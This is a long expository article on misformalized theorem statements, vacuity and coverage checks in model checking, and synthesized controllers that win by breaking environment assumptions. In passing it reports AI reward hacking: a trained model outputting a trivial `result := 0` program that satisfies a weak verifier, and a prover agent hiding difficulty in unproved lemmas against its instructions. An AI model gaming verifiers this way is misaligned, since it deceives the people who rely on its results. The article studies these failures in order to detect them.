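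The OEIS results need similar caution. *OEIS Open* reports that human review of all 44 conjectures AlphaProof Nexus resolved found no misformalization. Tsoukalas and colleagues themselves describe the 44 as proved conjectures that people had checked by hand and judged to be both faithfully stated and new. There may have been only 44 proofs, all of which passed, or there may have been more, of which 44 remained after the review. In the second case, the 44 can't be used to estimate how often AlphaProof Nexus proved the wrong statement.

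### Finding errors by proving them

The density corrections are also the best argument that strong search helps people find and fix bad statements. When a prover quickly proves a famous open problem, people have a reason to reread the statement, and the prover can try again once they have repaired it. Problem 124 ended similarly, with Bloom planning to keep the harder version listed as open.

Search exposes the gap only if someone who knows the intended meaning checks the result. Ben Green's list of open problems includes the question of whether two spaces of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions. The proof could not have shown that this was the wrong case, and the researchers found out only because Green told them he had meant complex-valued functions. Numerical work then suggested a counterexample, and the system proved that it settles the intended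 question.

Checking whether outputs match the intent also takes a lot of work. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of the Gemini study was the last step, checking whether a valid answer was new and addressed the intended problem. An expert can review each of nine proofs of open problems, but Tan's first training run called the verifier about 200,000 times, and outputs from only five prompts were available to read afterwards. Unnoticed errors during training also affect the resulting model.

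### A hard proof as evidence for its statement

Buzzard remarked in the discussion of Problem 124 that the proof was very short, and that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. If faulty statements tend to have short proofs, a long proof should be some evidence that a statement is not faulty.

The formula can take proof length into account. If a tenth of the 25 wrong statements in the example above needed a long proof, compared with 80% of the 24 right ones (these percentages are also invented), about 2.5 wrong statements and 19 right ones would have long proofs. A statement with a long proof would then have about a 12% chance of being wrong, down from 51% for all statements, and one with a short proof would have about an 82% chance.

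How far this works in practice depends on two rates that nobody has measured. James Hanson objected in the same discussion that Buzzard was relying on a theorem of logic about artificial statements. No theorem shows that mathematically interesting results need long proofs, and nobody can rule out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some statements that match the intent certainly have short proofs. Feng and colleagues estimate that the right expert could easily have settled any of the open questions that Aletheia answered, and that some were about as hard as graduate exercises.

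A misstated problem can also be hard. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of Erdős Problem 75, and only outside experts recognized that it was not the intended problem. The website had accurately copied the statement from a paper in which Erdős had misstated the problem. A long proof is even weaker evidence that the statement matches the intent when an error barely changes the difficulty, as with the olympiad problem that had 1993 red points instead of 1991.

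The length of a proof matters less than whether a mistake in its statement would have made the proof impossible. Suppose the definition of one sporadic group in Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups mistakenly described some other group. The real sporadic group would then be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. The proof is therefore strong evidence against that kind of mistake, but it is no evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a list that covers too much is easier to prove complete.

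If a proof never uses one of the hypotheses, as with the extra hypothesis in Problem 124, a reader can delete that hypothesis without having to check whether it was right.

### Models that recognize the intent

There is some reason to think that a capable enough model will see what people meant and refuse the shortcut. AI audits found mistakes in the *Annals* statements that expert reviewers had missed, and Aletheia might have avoided most of its misreadings if someone had given it the website's definitions.

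However, an agent can recognize the intent without acting on it. The AlphaProof Nexus agent had instructions not to hide the main difficulty of a problem in a single unproved lemma, but Tsoukalas and colleagues report that it often did so. Those attempts did not count as proofs, because Lean flags unproved lemmas. Lean does not flag a proof of a statement that is too weak.

When the reward comes only from the verifier, training can also favour a trivial program even if the model understands the task. Suppose the model in Tan's experiment had understood the cowbell problem. It could have written a real packing algorithm, which would also have verified because its answer is never negative. But a longer program has more places where verification can fail, and it would have got no more reward than `result := 0`, so training would still have favoured the constant. Reporting that the specification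 was too weak would have brought less reward than either program.

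## Vacuous satisfaction in model checking

The program that answered every cowbell problem with 0 passed because its specification required almost nothing. A specification can also contain a sensible requirement that never applies. Software can often detect this, even without access to the intended meaning.

### Requests that never come

Describing the problem takes three operators of temporal logic. As before, $G$ means "always". $F$ means "now or at some later step", and $X$ means "at the next step". A system satisfies a formula built from these if the formula holds on every run of the system. The standard example is the requirement that the system eventually grants every request:

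$$G(\mathit{req} \to F\,\mathit{grant})$$

Like the two processes that stay idle forever, a system in which no request ever occurs satisfies this formula vacuously. It is easy to build such a system by accident, for example by connecting the request signal to the wrong wire in the model. A failed check produces a counterexample, but when a formula passes, most tools stop without giving any further information, as Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*.

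Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace the idea to Beatty and Bryant, who described a simple form of the problem in 1994 and called it antecedent failure. A formula $G(p \to q)$ suffers from antecedent failure if $p$ is false in every state the system can reach, so that $q$ makes no difference. In 1997, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh extended the idea to other temporal formulas. By their definition, a formula passes vacuously if it has a subformula that one could replace with any other formula without making the whole false. In the request example, that subformula is $F\,\mathit{grant}$.

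The IBM researchers reported that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Without the vacuity check, engineers would have recorded those specifications as verified. The researchers also wrote that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. With the request formula, for instance, the design might never leave its reset state, the formula might name the wrong signal, or the model of the environment might never send a request. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb from one company's hardware projects in the 1990s, and it covers only first runs, not the vacuous passes that remain in finished products.

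### Replacing part of a formula

It is impossible to try every replacement for a subformula, but if the subformula occurs only once, a single replacement is enough. The right replacement depends on the subformula's polarity, which is positive if it lies inside an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. In $p \to q$, which means "not $p$, or $q$", $p$ has negative polarity and $q$ has positive polarity.

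Making a positive subformula true in more situations can only help the whole formula hold. The hardest replacement is therefore "false", and a formula that survives it would survive any other. For a negative subformula, the hardest replacement is "true". Kupferman and Vardi applied this method to a wide class of temporal formulas in 1999. It has four steps:

1. Check the original formula, and continue only if it holds.
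2. Replace one subformula with "false" if its polarity is positive, or with "true" if it is negative.
3. Check the new formula. If it holds, the original passed vacuously.
4. If it fails, keep the counterexample and repeat with the next subformula.

Only the smallest subformulas need testing. If replacing the whole of $F\,\mathit{grant}$ makes no difference, replacing $\mathit{grant}$ inside it can't make a difference either.

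Here is a system with three states to try this on:

- *Idle*, with no request and no grant. The system can stay here or move to *waiting*.
- *Waiting*, where $\mathit{req}$ is true. The next state is always *granted*.
- *Granted*, where $\mathit{grant}$ is true. The next state is always *idle*.

The system starts in *idle*. The request formula holds, because requests occur only in *waiting* and a grant always follows. $\mathit{req}$ is negative in the formula, so the method replaces it with "true". This leaves $GF\,\mathit{grant}$, which requires grants to keep occurring forever. That fails, because the system can stay in *idle* forever. Replacing $\mathit{grant}$, which is positive, with "false" leaves $G\neg\mathit{req}$, which requires that no request ever occurs. That fails too, because the system can move from *idle* to *waiting*. Since both replacements fail, the original pass was not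 vacuous.

The counterexample to $G\neg\mathit{req}$ is useful in itself. It is a run that contains a request, and since the system satisfies the original formula, the same run must also contain the grant:

$$\textit{idle} \to \textit{waiting} \to \textit{granted} \to \textit{idle} \to \cdots$$

This is an *interesting witness*, a run on which the formula holds for a non-trivial reason. An engineer can inspect it after a pass, much as they would inspect a counterexample after a failure.

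Removing one of the two moves from *idle* changes the result:

| Possible moves from *idle* | $G(\mathit{req} \to F\,\mathit{grant})$ | $GF\,\mathit{grant}$ | $G\neg\mathit{req}$ | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay, or go to *waiting* | holds | fails | fails | not vacuous |
| Stay only | holds | fails | holds | vacuous in $\mathit{grant}$ |
| Go to *waiting* only | holds | holds | fails | vacuous in $\mathit{req}$ |

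If the system can only stay in *idle*, no request ever occurs, which is antecedent failure. If it must go to *waiting*, it cycles through the three states forever and keeps issuing grants. The formula then passes vacuously, but this does not necessarily indicate an error. An arbiter that gives each process a turn in rotation, whether or not the process has made a request, would produce the same result, and its designers might intend this.

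Engineers do encounter such harmless cases. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that, according to published studies, users do not regard every vacuity as a problem. This seems to contradict the IBM claim, made by Ben-David and three other researchers, that vacuous passes always revealed a real problem. The likely explanation is that the 1997 method handled only a restricted set of formulas, while later methods examine more formulas in finer detail and so flag more passes. In 2007, Ben-David and others proposed a narrower check that looks only for preconditions that never occur. It would flag the system that stays in *idle* and ignore the one that cycles.

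The cost of Kupferman and Vardi's method is modest. If checking a formula of length $n$ on a system $M$ takes time $C_M(n)$, then testing a formula $\varphi$ of length $|\varphi|$ for vacuity takes time

$$O\big(|\varphi| \cdot C_M(|\varphi|)\big),$$

or roughly one extra check for each subformula. The example took two. Later algorithms share work between the checks, and one by Gurfinkel and Chechik finds every vacuous subformula in a single pass.

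A report that two subformulas are vacuous doesn't mean that both are unnecessary. Suppose a plant keeps two pumps running at all times, and the specification is that at least one is always running:

$$G(\mathit{pump}_1 \lor \mathit{pump}_2)$$

If either pump is replaced with "false", the formula still holds because the other pump is running. Replacing both leaves $G(\text{false})$, which fails. An engineer who deleted everything on the tool's list would be left with an impossible requirement. Gurfinkel and Chechik's earlier paper *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* therefore also considers several subformulas at once.

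### When a variable occurs more than once

Polarity replacement can fail if the same variable occurs with both polarities. Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss a formula that requires the next value of $p$ to be settled in advance:

$$AG\big((AX\,p) \lor (AX\,\neg p)\big)$$

Here $A$ means "on every run from this state", so the formula says that in every state, $p$ is either true in all possible next states or false in all of them. Replacing $p$ with "true" makes the left half true, and replacing it with "false" makes the right half true. A tool that tried only these two constants would report every pass as vacuous. But $p$ matters, since the formula fails in any system that can reach a state with both a possible next state where $p$ is true and one where it is false.

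The original definition, which allows any formula as a replacement, does not solve the problem and is harder to compute. For CTL, the branching-time logic of this example, Kupferman and Vardi showed that deciding whether a repeated subformula matters is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

The results are also unstable, as Armoni and colleagues showed in 2003. In a system with a single state that always returns to itself, the formula above holds whatever replaces $p$, so the pass counts as vacuous. If an unrelated component adds a variable $q$ that can be true or false at the next step, the formula fails with $q$ in place of $p$. The pass then no longer counts as vacuous, even though nothing about $p$ has changed.

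The result can even depend on the logical language. Consider a system in which $p$ is true at the first step and false from then on, and the formula

$$X\,q \to XX\,q,$$

which says that if $q$ holds at the second step, it also holds at the third. Formulas about the present and future can't distinguish those two steps, because everything from the second step onward looks the same as everything from the third. The formula therefore holds whatever replaces $q$. If the language also has an operator for "at the previous step", one can replace $q$ with "$p$ was true at the previous step". That is true at the second step and false at the third, so the formula fails. Neither the system nor the original formula has changed, but the pass has stopped being vacuous.

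Armoni and colleagues replaced the subformula with a new variable $x$ that can be true or false at any step, regardless of what the system does. If the formula holds for every choice of $x$, the subformula is irrelevant. For formulas about single runs, such as the request formula, this method avoids the problems above and takes about as much computation as ordinary model checking.

Gurfinkel and Chechik found that the solution fails for branching formulas such as the one about $p$. In the one-state system, the state has only one successor, so $x$ has a single next value and the formula holds whatever that value is. But one can also draw the same system with two identical states, either of which may come next. Then $x$ can be true in one state and false in the other, and the formula fails. No formula of the logic distinguishes the two drawings, so the vacuity check should not either. They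 therefore call a pass vacuous only if the subformula is irrelevant in *every* system with equivalent behavior. By that definition, the formula about $p$ does not pass vacuously in either drawing.

Checking vacuity under their definition takes exponentially more computation in general than model checking. For formulas that make claims only about all runs, and never that some run exists, the tool can instead add a component that sets $x$ freely, put $x$ in place of the subformula and run the model checker once. The request formula and the one about $p$ are both of this kind. All these definitions agree when the subformula occurs only once, so a reader of a vacuity report needs to know the tool's definition only if the formula repeats a variable.

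Simplified models can also hide vacuity. Engineers often check a smaller model that allows every run of the real system and some additional ones, since a claim about all runs that holds for the smaller model also holds for the real system. But requests might occur only in the additional runs, in which case a formula about requests can pass non-vacuously on the simplified model and vacuously on the real system. Replaying the interesting witness on the full design would expose this, because the design could not produce that run. Gurfinkel and Chechik prove that, under their definition, a claim about all runs that is vacuous on the simplified model is also vacuous on the real system.

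### Changing the system instead of the formula

A non-vacuous pass shows that each part of a formula affects the result, but not that the formulas cover everything the system should do. Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999) explain in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* that a bug can escape model checking if the faulty behavior violates none of the properties being checked. Coverage analysis looks for such gaps by changing the system and checking the same formulas again.

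Hoskote and colleagues measure coverage in model checking by flipping the value of one signal in one state. If the formulas still hold, they do not depend on that value, and the state is uncovered for that signal. In software testing, "coverage" often means the share of the code that the tests execute. That measure is useless in model checking because, as *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* notes, a model checker visits every reachable part of the design.

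In the three-state system, flipping $\mathit{grant}$ to false in *granted* makes the request formula fail. Flipping it to true in *idle* or *waiting* makes no difference, so two of the three states are uncovered. The uncovered states reveal an omission: the formula allows grants that nobody requested. One way to rule those out is a second formula, which forbids a grant at the start and directly after any step without a request:

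$$\neg\mathit{grant} \,\land\, G(\neg\mathit{req} \to X\,\neg\mathit{grant})$$

Together, the two formulas cover all three states:

| State where $\mathit{grant}$ is flipped | Request formula | Formula against unrequested grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Idle* | holds | fails |
| *Waiting* | holds | fails |
| *Granted* | fails | holds |

Chockler and colleagues argue that coverage should apply only to signals that the system controls. Flipping $\mathit{req}$ would make no sense if requests come from outside, because the system must handle every pattern of requests. If a signal helps determine the system's next state, flipping it also changes the system's transitions. Their method therefore redirects every transition into the affected state to its "twin", the state that differs only in that signal.

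They also suggest fixing a signal at 0 or 1 throughout the design. Suppose a network chip has a signal that makes it resend lost messages, and every formula still holds with that signal fixed at 0. The specification may be incomplete because nobody wrote a requirement about lost messages. Or the formulas may already require every message to arrive, and the resending circuit may be redundant because the chip meets that requirement without it. An engineer can't tell from the coverage result alone which explanation is right.

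Complete coverage is not always desirable. Chockler and colleagues criticize an approach by Katz and others that compares the design with the most permissive system the specification allows and requires the two to behave identically. A specification that passes this test fully describes the design, but people usually want a specification to leave the designer some freedom. If an early grant does no harm, the formula forbidding unrequested grants is unnecessarily restrictive, and a correct redesign might violate it.

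The direct method requires a separate model check for every state and signal, which is impractical for a large chip. Hoskote and colleagues devised an algorithm that takes about as much computation as ordinary model checking, but it works only for a restricted class of formulas and computes a somewhat different set of states. Chockler and colleagues found some of its results strange. For example, it counts the formula $q \to q$ as covering every state where $q$ is true, though that formula holds in every system and so covers nothing. They proposed algorithms for the whole of CTL that exploit the overlap between the many slightly altered systems. Because definitions of coverage differ, a coverage percentage means little unless it is reported with the definition used.

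### Mistakes that pass both checks

Vacuity checks change the formula and coverage checks change the system, but both only compare the system with the formula, so both can pass when the two contain the same mistake. Suppose the process that receives a grant needs it for two steps to finish its work, but the designer didn't know this. The three-state system withdraws the grant after one step. Both formulas hold, neither passes vacuously, and together they cover $\mathit{grant}$ in every state, even though the system withdraws the grant too early.

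Such shared mistakes are likely in practice. Chockler and colleagues observe that the designer often writes the specification too, so the designer probably overlooked any behavior missing from it. A second person might catch the error by reading the interesting witness, which shows the grant lasting only one step, but would have to know that two steps are necessary.

Flipping single values also misses some weak requirements. The request formula sets no deadline, so a grant that arrives a million steps after the request would satisfy it. No flip in the three-state system reveals this, because a flip can only add or remove a grant, not delay one. Neither check can detect anything outside the model. If the model has no variable for temperature, for example, no change to its formulas or states will reveal that the chip overheats.

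### What tools check

The verification tool FormalCheck already had several sanity checks in the 1990s. Chockler and colleagues report that it searched for enabling conditions that never became true, tried replacing constraints with "false", and tracked variables that played no part in a check.

Similar checks now exist for software. The Certora Prover tests smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, against rules that users write. In one example from Certora, a rule begins by assuming that address 0 holds none of a certain token, which it expresses by looking up that address's balance. But the contract rejects any balance lookup for address 0, so every run aborts before reaching the claim the rule was meant to test. Certora's vacuity check adds the claim "false" to the rule. This claim fails if any run reaches it, so if the tool reports that it holds, no run did. The check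 works like replacing the right-hand side of the request formula with "false", and it can also expose contradictory assumptions like those in the faulty CombiBench theorems.

The check establishes only that at least one input reaches the claims. A rule about transfers would pass it even if the rule's assumptions accidentally allowed only transfers of zero tokens. Certora warns that the check is not a good measure of coverage. According to Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, these checks run only if the user turns them on. The basic mode looks for vacuous rules and trivial invariants. The advanced mode adds further checks but also flags some correct rules, so the documentation recommends starting with the basic mode. Someone who receives a Certora result should therefore ask which mode produced it.

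Coverage analysis is less common for software. *Static coverage in deductive software verification*, a paper from Amazon, reports that most techniques for finding faulty specifications look only for vacuous proofs, usually by trying to prove a contradiction at various points in the program. The paper applies the model-checking notion of coverage to software, counting part of a program as covered if changing it could make verification fail. This test would flag a "sort" that always returns an empty list only if it contained code that the specification ignored. If its only line returned the empty list, changing that line could break the ordering requirement, so the program would count as fully covered.

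Automatic checks are more useful when language models write the properties, because the models can produce them faster than people can read them. *LASA* (2025), a system that uses language models to help write security properties for chips, relies on Kupferman and Vardi's theorems to test for vacuity. A large set of generated properties can also contain some that add nothing, whatever the design. For example, if one formula requires grants to keep occurring forever, the request formula is redundant. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* extends vacuity to cases like this, where there is a specification but no system yet. Such a check is therefore also useful before synthesis, in which software builds the system from the specification.

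## Synthesized systems that satisfy a specification by breaking its assumptions

In reactive synthesis, an algorithm builds a system from a specification or reports that no system can satisfy it, whereas a model checker tests an existing system. *TempoBench* (2025) describes the synthesis task as an infinite game. At each step, the environment sets the inputs and then the system sets the outputs. The system wins if it can satisfy the specification whatever the inputs are.

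Few useful specifications are achievable in an environment that may do anything at all. A robot can't patrol two rooms if the door between them never opens. Specifications for synthesis therefore usually have the form

$$\text{assumptions} \to \text{guarantees},$$

where the assumptions describe the environment and the guarantees describe the system's job. But this implication holds vacuously when its left side is false, so a system can win by making the assumptions fail, after which it owes nothing. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one.

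### A robot that keeps its door shut

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a robot that has to patrol through a door. Here is a version small enough to check by hand. In the first room, the robot can stand either on the doorstep or clear of the door. From either spot it can go through to the second room when the door is open, and it can come back the same way. The specification has two assumptions and a guarantee:

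- A closed door stays closed while the robot is on the doorstep: $G((\mathit{closed} \land \mathit{doorstep}) \to X\,\mathit{closed})$.
- The door is open again and again: $GF\,\mathit{open}$.
- The robot must visit each room again and again: $GF\,\mathit{room}_1 \land GF\,\mathit{room}_2$.

The intended controller waits away from the door and goes through when it opens. Suppose instead the robot starts on the doorstep with the door closed and never moves. Under the first assumption, the door stays closed, so the second assumption fails.

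| What happens | Assumptions | Robot patrols | Implication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot waits clear and goes through whenever the door opens, which it keeps doing | both hold | yes | true |
| Robot waits clear, but the door never opens | second fails | no | true |
| Robot stays on the doorstep and the door stays closed | second fails | no | true |
| Robot stays on the doorstep and the door opens anyway | first fails | no | true |
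| Door keeps opening and the robot ignores it | both hold | no | false |

The robot loses only if both assumptions hold and it fails to patrol. It prevents that combination by staying on the doorstep. The formula also has the same truth value whether the door stays shut on its own or the robot holds it shut.

*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports that a physical Lego forklift running a synthesized controller sometimes stopped and never moved again. One assumption in the specification was that the forklift's station would not change while the forklift was stopping, and by standing still, it forced the environment to violate the assumptions. The engineers found the cause by having their tool label every transition of the 80-state controller with the reason for including it, and then changed the specification.

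### Why GR(1) permits it

Synthesis from full linear temporal logic, the logic of formulas about single runs, can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many robotics projects therefore use a restricted class called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give its winning condition:

$$(GF\,p_1 \land \dots \land GF\,p_m) \to (GF\,q_1 \land \dots \land GF\,q_n)$$

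Each $p_i$ is a condition the environment should make true repeatedly, and each $q_j$ is a goal of the system. A GR(1) specification can also contain starting conditions and safety rules that limit each side's moves from one step to the next. The computation grows only with the square of the number of states. The door specification is a GR(1) specification, and its first assumption is a safety rule for the door.

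GR(1) does prevent one version of this behavior. In an example from the 2014 survey by Bloem and colleagues, the environment is assumed to keep sending requests, but to wait for a grant before sending the next one. The system must grant each request at the next step. If it never grants anything, the requests have to stop, which breaks the first assumption. Under an ordinary implication, the system would still satisfy the specification. GR(1) uses a stricter implication that requires the system to obey its safety rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. Refusing the first grant breaks one of the system's rules at once, so the system violates the specification.

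The trick also works if the system only has to grant each request *eventually*. No step definitely violates this requirement, because the grant could still come later. This is also why the robot on the doorstep can block without violating its specification.

The standard algorithm has no preference for the intended controller either. It works backwards from each goal and collects the positions from which the system can always do one of these things:

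- reach the goal
- move to a position closer to the goal
- wait while some environment assumption remains unfulfilled

As Ehlers and colleagues explain, the waiting option doesn't require that the environment be *able* to fulfil the assumption. Standing clear of the door and standing on the doorstep both count as waiting. A position where the environment has no legal move is an immediate win for the system, so the algorithm may find it before it finds moves toward the goal. When it builds the controller, it gives priority to the moves it found first.

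Ehlers and colleagues demonstrate this on a 15 by 8 grid, where a robot patrols between two cells while an obstacle moves around the same grid. The specification assumes that the obstacle will eventually move away after being next to the robot for a long time. When the obstacle is in a corner, the synthesized controller sends the robot to its goal only if the robot is already very close to it. Otherwise, it sends the robot to pin the obstacle in the corner.

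The synthesis algorithm computes exactly which positions the system can win from, without any learning, and the controller it returns provably satisfies the specification. A language model that returns `result := 0` might do better with different training, but a more accurate synthesis algorithm could still return the blocking robot, because that robot correctly solves the problem as written.

### Assumptions the system cannot break

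One remedy is to check for breakable assumptions before running the synthesis. Klein and Pnueli called a specification "well-separated" if the system cannot force the environment to violate the assumptions. The test replaces the system's guarantees with the formula "false", which nothing can satisfy, and solves the resulting game. If the system can still win, it can only do so by forcing the environment to break an assumption. The robot on the doorstep can win this game, so the door specification is not well-separated. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) include the test in a pipeline that generates robot control software, where it can also identify a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem.

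*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) allows an assumption only if some environment can satisfy it no matter what the system does. This excludes, for example, the assumption that the system's own output signal eventually goes high, since the system could keep it low.

The restriction excludes the door assumptions if the robot starts on the doorstep of a closed door. It allows them if the door starts open, because a door that never closes satisfies both assumptions whatever the robot does. But if the door closes while the robot is in the first room, the robot can still step onto the doorstep and trap the door. The test that Conner and colleagues use therefore covers states beyond the start, and reports whether the trap is unavoidable from the beginning or only reachable later.

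The door specification is easy to repair by hand. The second assumption becomes

$$GF(\mathit{open} \lor \mathit{doorstep}),$$

so the door no longer has to open while the robot is in the way. A robot that stays on the doorstep now makes the assumption true and still has to patrol. Ehlers and colleagues consider this kind of repair and reject it as a general solution, because the exceptions can be numerous and hard to find.

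Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that adds assumptions to a specification that no system can satisfy. It forbids some of the environment's moves and requires fairness for others, meaning that if the environment has infinitely many chances to make a move, it makes that move infinitely often. The robot can't break a fairness assumption about opening the door by standing on the doorstep, because the door has no chance to open while the robot is there.

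This approach also has drawbacks. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, though for simpler specifications a set with no unnecessary moves can be found efficiently. There may also be no single weakest assumption, so the designer has to choose. An assumption that the system can't break may also be unrealistic. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss a controller that must grant requests but may not give a grant just after a cancel signal. Assuming that the cancel signal is never sent makes the specification achievable, and an environment could easily satisfy that assumption, but the resulting system would ignore the signal.

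### Controllers that leave the environment a way out

The designer can also keep the specification and use a different algorithm. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, require that the environment always retain some way to fulfil its $GF$ assumptions. Let $R$ be the set of infinite runs that a controller allows, $R_A$ the runs in $R$ that satisfy those assumptions, and $\mathrm{pfx}$ the set of all finite beginnings of a set of runs. The extra condition is

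$$\mathrm{pfx}(R) = \mathrm{pfx}(R_A).$$

The condition is that at every point in a run, the run can still continue in a way that satisfies the assumptions. A controller that stays on the doorstep violates this condition because the door can never open again. A controller that waits clear of the door satisfies it, even if the door happens to stay closed.

Adding another GR(1) formula to the specification can't achieve the same thing, because such a formula is true or false of a single run and the condition depends on which other runs were possible. Majumdar and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm so that a waiting position counts only if some path leads out of it. In the worst case, the number of steps still grows with the square of the number of states.

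They tested it on mazes in which a robot and an obstacle each have to keep visiting their own corners and share a narrow passage. The obstacle's visits are an assumption. In every maze of this kind, the standard algorithm in the synthesis tool slugs returned a robot that blocks the obstacle:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard: states | Standard: time | New: states | New: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
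| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

The blocking controllers are much smaller because parking in the right cell takes far less planning than taking turns forever. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle move faster and jump over the robot, blocking stopped working. The standard controller for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926, much closer to the new algorithm's 6,000.

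Ehlers and colleagues had earlier developed a similar method. Their controller works through both its own goals and the environment's, giving the environment a chance to reach each of its goals, and avoids moves that leave the environment without a legal reply. On a 32-by-32-cell maze, this raised the total computing time from about 28 seconds to 464. In some specifications the environment can get stuck on its own, so no such controller exists. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert's *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* also synthesizes systems that avoid exploiting breakable assumptions, and adds faster ways to detect such assumptions.

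A way out that exists in the model may not exist in reality. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, an obstacle has to return to its corner to recharge before going on to the next, but the robot blocks the way back and leaves open a path to the next corner. The condition also sets no deadline, like the request formula, so it permits a robot to block the door for a very long time before moving aside.

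### Requiring a run that matters

Another approach applies the vacuity test while building the system. Chockler, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuity in synthesis*, use an arbiter that must eventually grant requests from two clients and never grant both at once. The smallest solution alternates between the two grants forever and pays no attention to the requests. Their method also requires an interesting witness for each part of the specification:

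$$A\,\varphi \ \land\ \bigwedge_{\psi} E\,\neg\varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot]$$

$A$ again means "on every run", $E$ means "on some run", and the bracket denotes the same replacement as in the vacuity test. A solver then searches for a system with a limited number of states that meets all these conditions.

In the door example, replacing $\mathit{room}_2$ with "false" makes the guarantee impossible, so the changed formula is true only when some assumption fails. The required witness is therefore a run on which both assumptions hold. A robot that never leaves the doorstep of a closed door has no such run, so the method excludes it. But because one witness is enough, the method would accept a robot that starts with the door open, patrols for as long as it stays open, and blocks it the first time it closes. The witness would be a run in which the door never closes. The condition of Majumdar and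 colleagues excludes this robot because the condition applies after every possible beginning of a run.

Non-vacuous synthesis can also help when a specification is missing requirements. Chockler and colleagues deleted requirements, such as the rule against unnecessary grants, from three arbiter specifications and then repeatedly asked for less vacuous systems. The results satisfied the complete specifications after three, four and one rounds respectively, though the method doesn't guarantee this in general. It is also slower than ordinary synthesis on average. For some specifications, there is always a larger, less vacuous system, so the user has to decide when to stop.

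### Auditing the finished controller

A specification may permit blocking even if a particular controller never blocks, so Conner and colleagues also examine the controller. Their software searches it for deadlocks, violations of the protocol between the controller and the robot's components, and traps from which it can no longer reach its goal. They tested several ways of writing the specifications in six comparisons, which included a coffee maker and a quadcopter. One way of expressing assumptions about retried actions, combined with a memory of unfinished ones, could produce controllers that satisfied the specification but entered a cycle with no route to the goal. The pipeline does not build a controller with a confirmed trap, but it only reports a diagnosis when a specification is not well-separated.

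Such an audit is also useful when a language model writes the controller. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that large reasoning models outperform reactive synthesis tools, and it uses a model checker to test the results. To make testing easier, it splits the specification into separate checks, each testing whether the assumptions imply one guarantee, so a controller that breaks an assumption passes them all.

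None of these methods covers what a controller should do when the environment breaks an assumption on its own. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane appears, the system satisfies its specification whatever it does next, so it may stop serving all of the planes.

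## Testing a statement before anyone proves it

Engineers can run the well-separation test before any controller exists, because it needs only the specification. Most mistakes in theorems and program specifications are also cheaper to find before anyone works on a proof. Here are seven tests, roughly in order of cost:

| Test | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluate the statement on small cases | Bad edge cases, truncated arithmetic, misread notation | Errors that appear only for large or infinite objects |
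| Search for counterexamples by computer | False statements with a small counterexample | Statements that a computer can't evaluate |
| Try to prove the negation | False statements whose counterexamples take some construction | True statements that are too weak |
| Try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone | Theorems that hold vacuously | Hypotheses that are consistent but too strong |
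| Prove known special cases | Statements that conflict with settled mathematics | Errors outside those cases |
| Prove expected facts about each new definition | Definitions that cover the wrong objects | Correct definitions used in the wrong place |
| Delete a hypothesis and recheck the proof | Hypotheses that do no work, sometimes because the conclusion is too weak | Missing hypotheses |

The last test needs a proof to recheck, but a proof of a special case will do.

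### Small cases and disproofs

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example that can be checked with six evaluations. The problem asks which whole number $t$ from 1 to 6 makes $P = t^2 - 12t + 180$ equal 160. The true values of $P$ are 169, 160, 153, 148, 145 and 144, so the answer is $t = 2$. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where $t^2 - 12t$ evaluates to 0 for all six values of $t$. $P$ is therefore always 180, and the formal statement is false at $t = 2$.

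Small cases can also show that a statement is too weak, if the tester includes cases where it should be false. In the misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the condition on the two primes should be false for $n = 20$ and $p = q = 3$, but Lean evaluates it as true.

Software can try many more cases than a person can. The counterexample checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote tries integers from −10 to 10 and small lists. Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a tool called Nitpick that converts a statement into constraints and uses a solver to look for a finite counterexample. This approach is harder to copy in Lean because Lean has a richer type system.

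When Maestro, the prover built by Li and colleagues, flags a statement as possibly false, it tries to prove the negation and, in parallel, to build a concrete example that satisfies every hypothesis but not the conclusion. Maestro accepts either one only if it compiles against the original definitions and hypotheses. If neither does, Maestro reports the flag as unverified.

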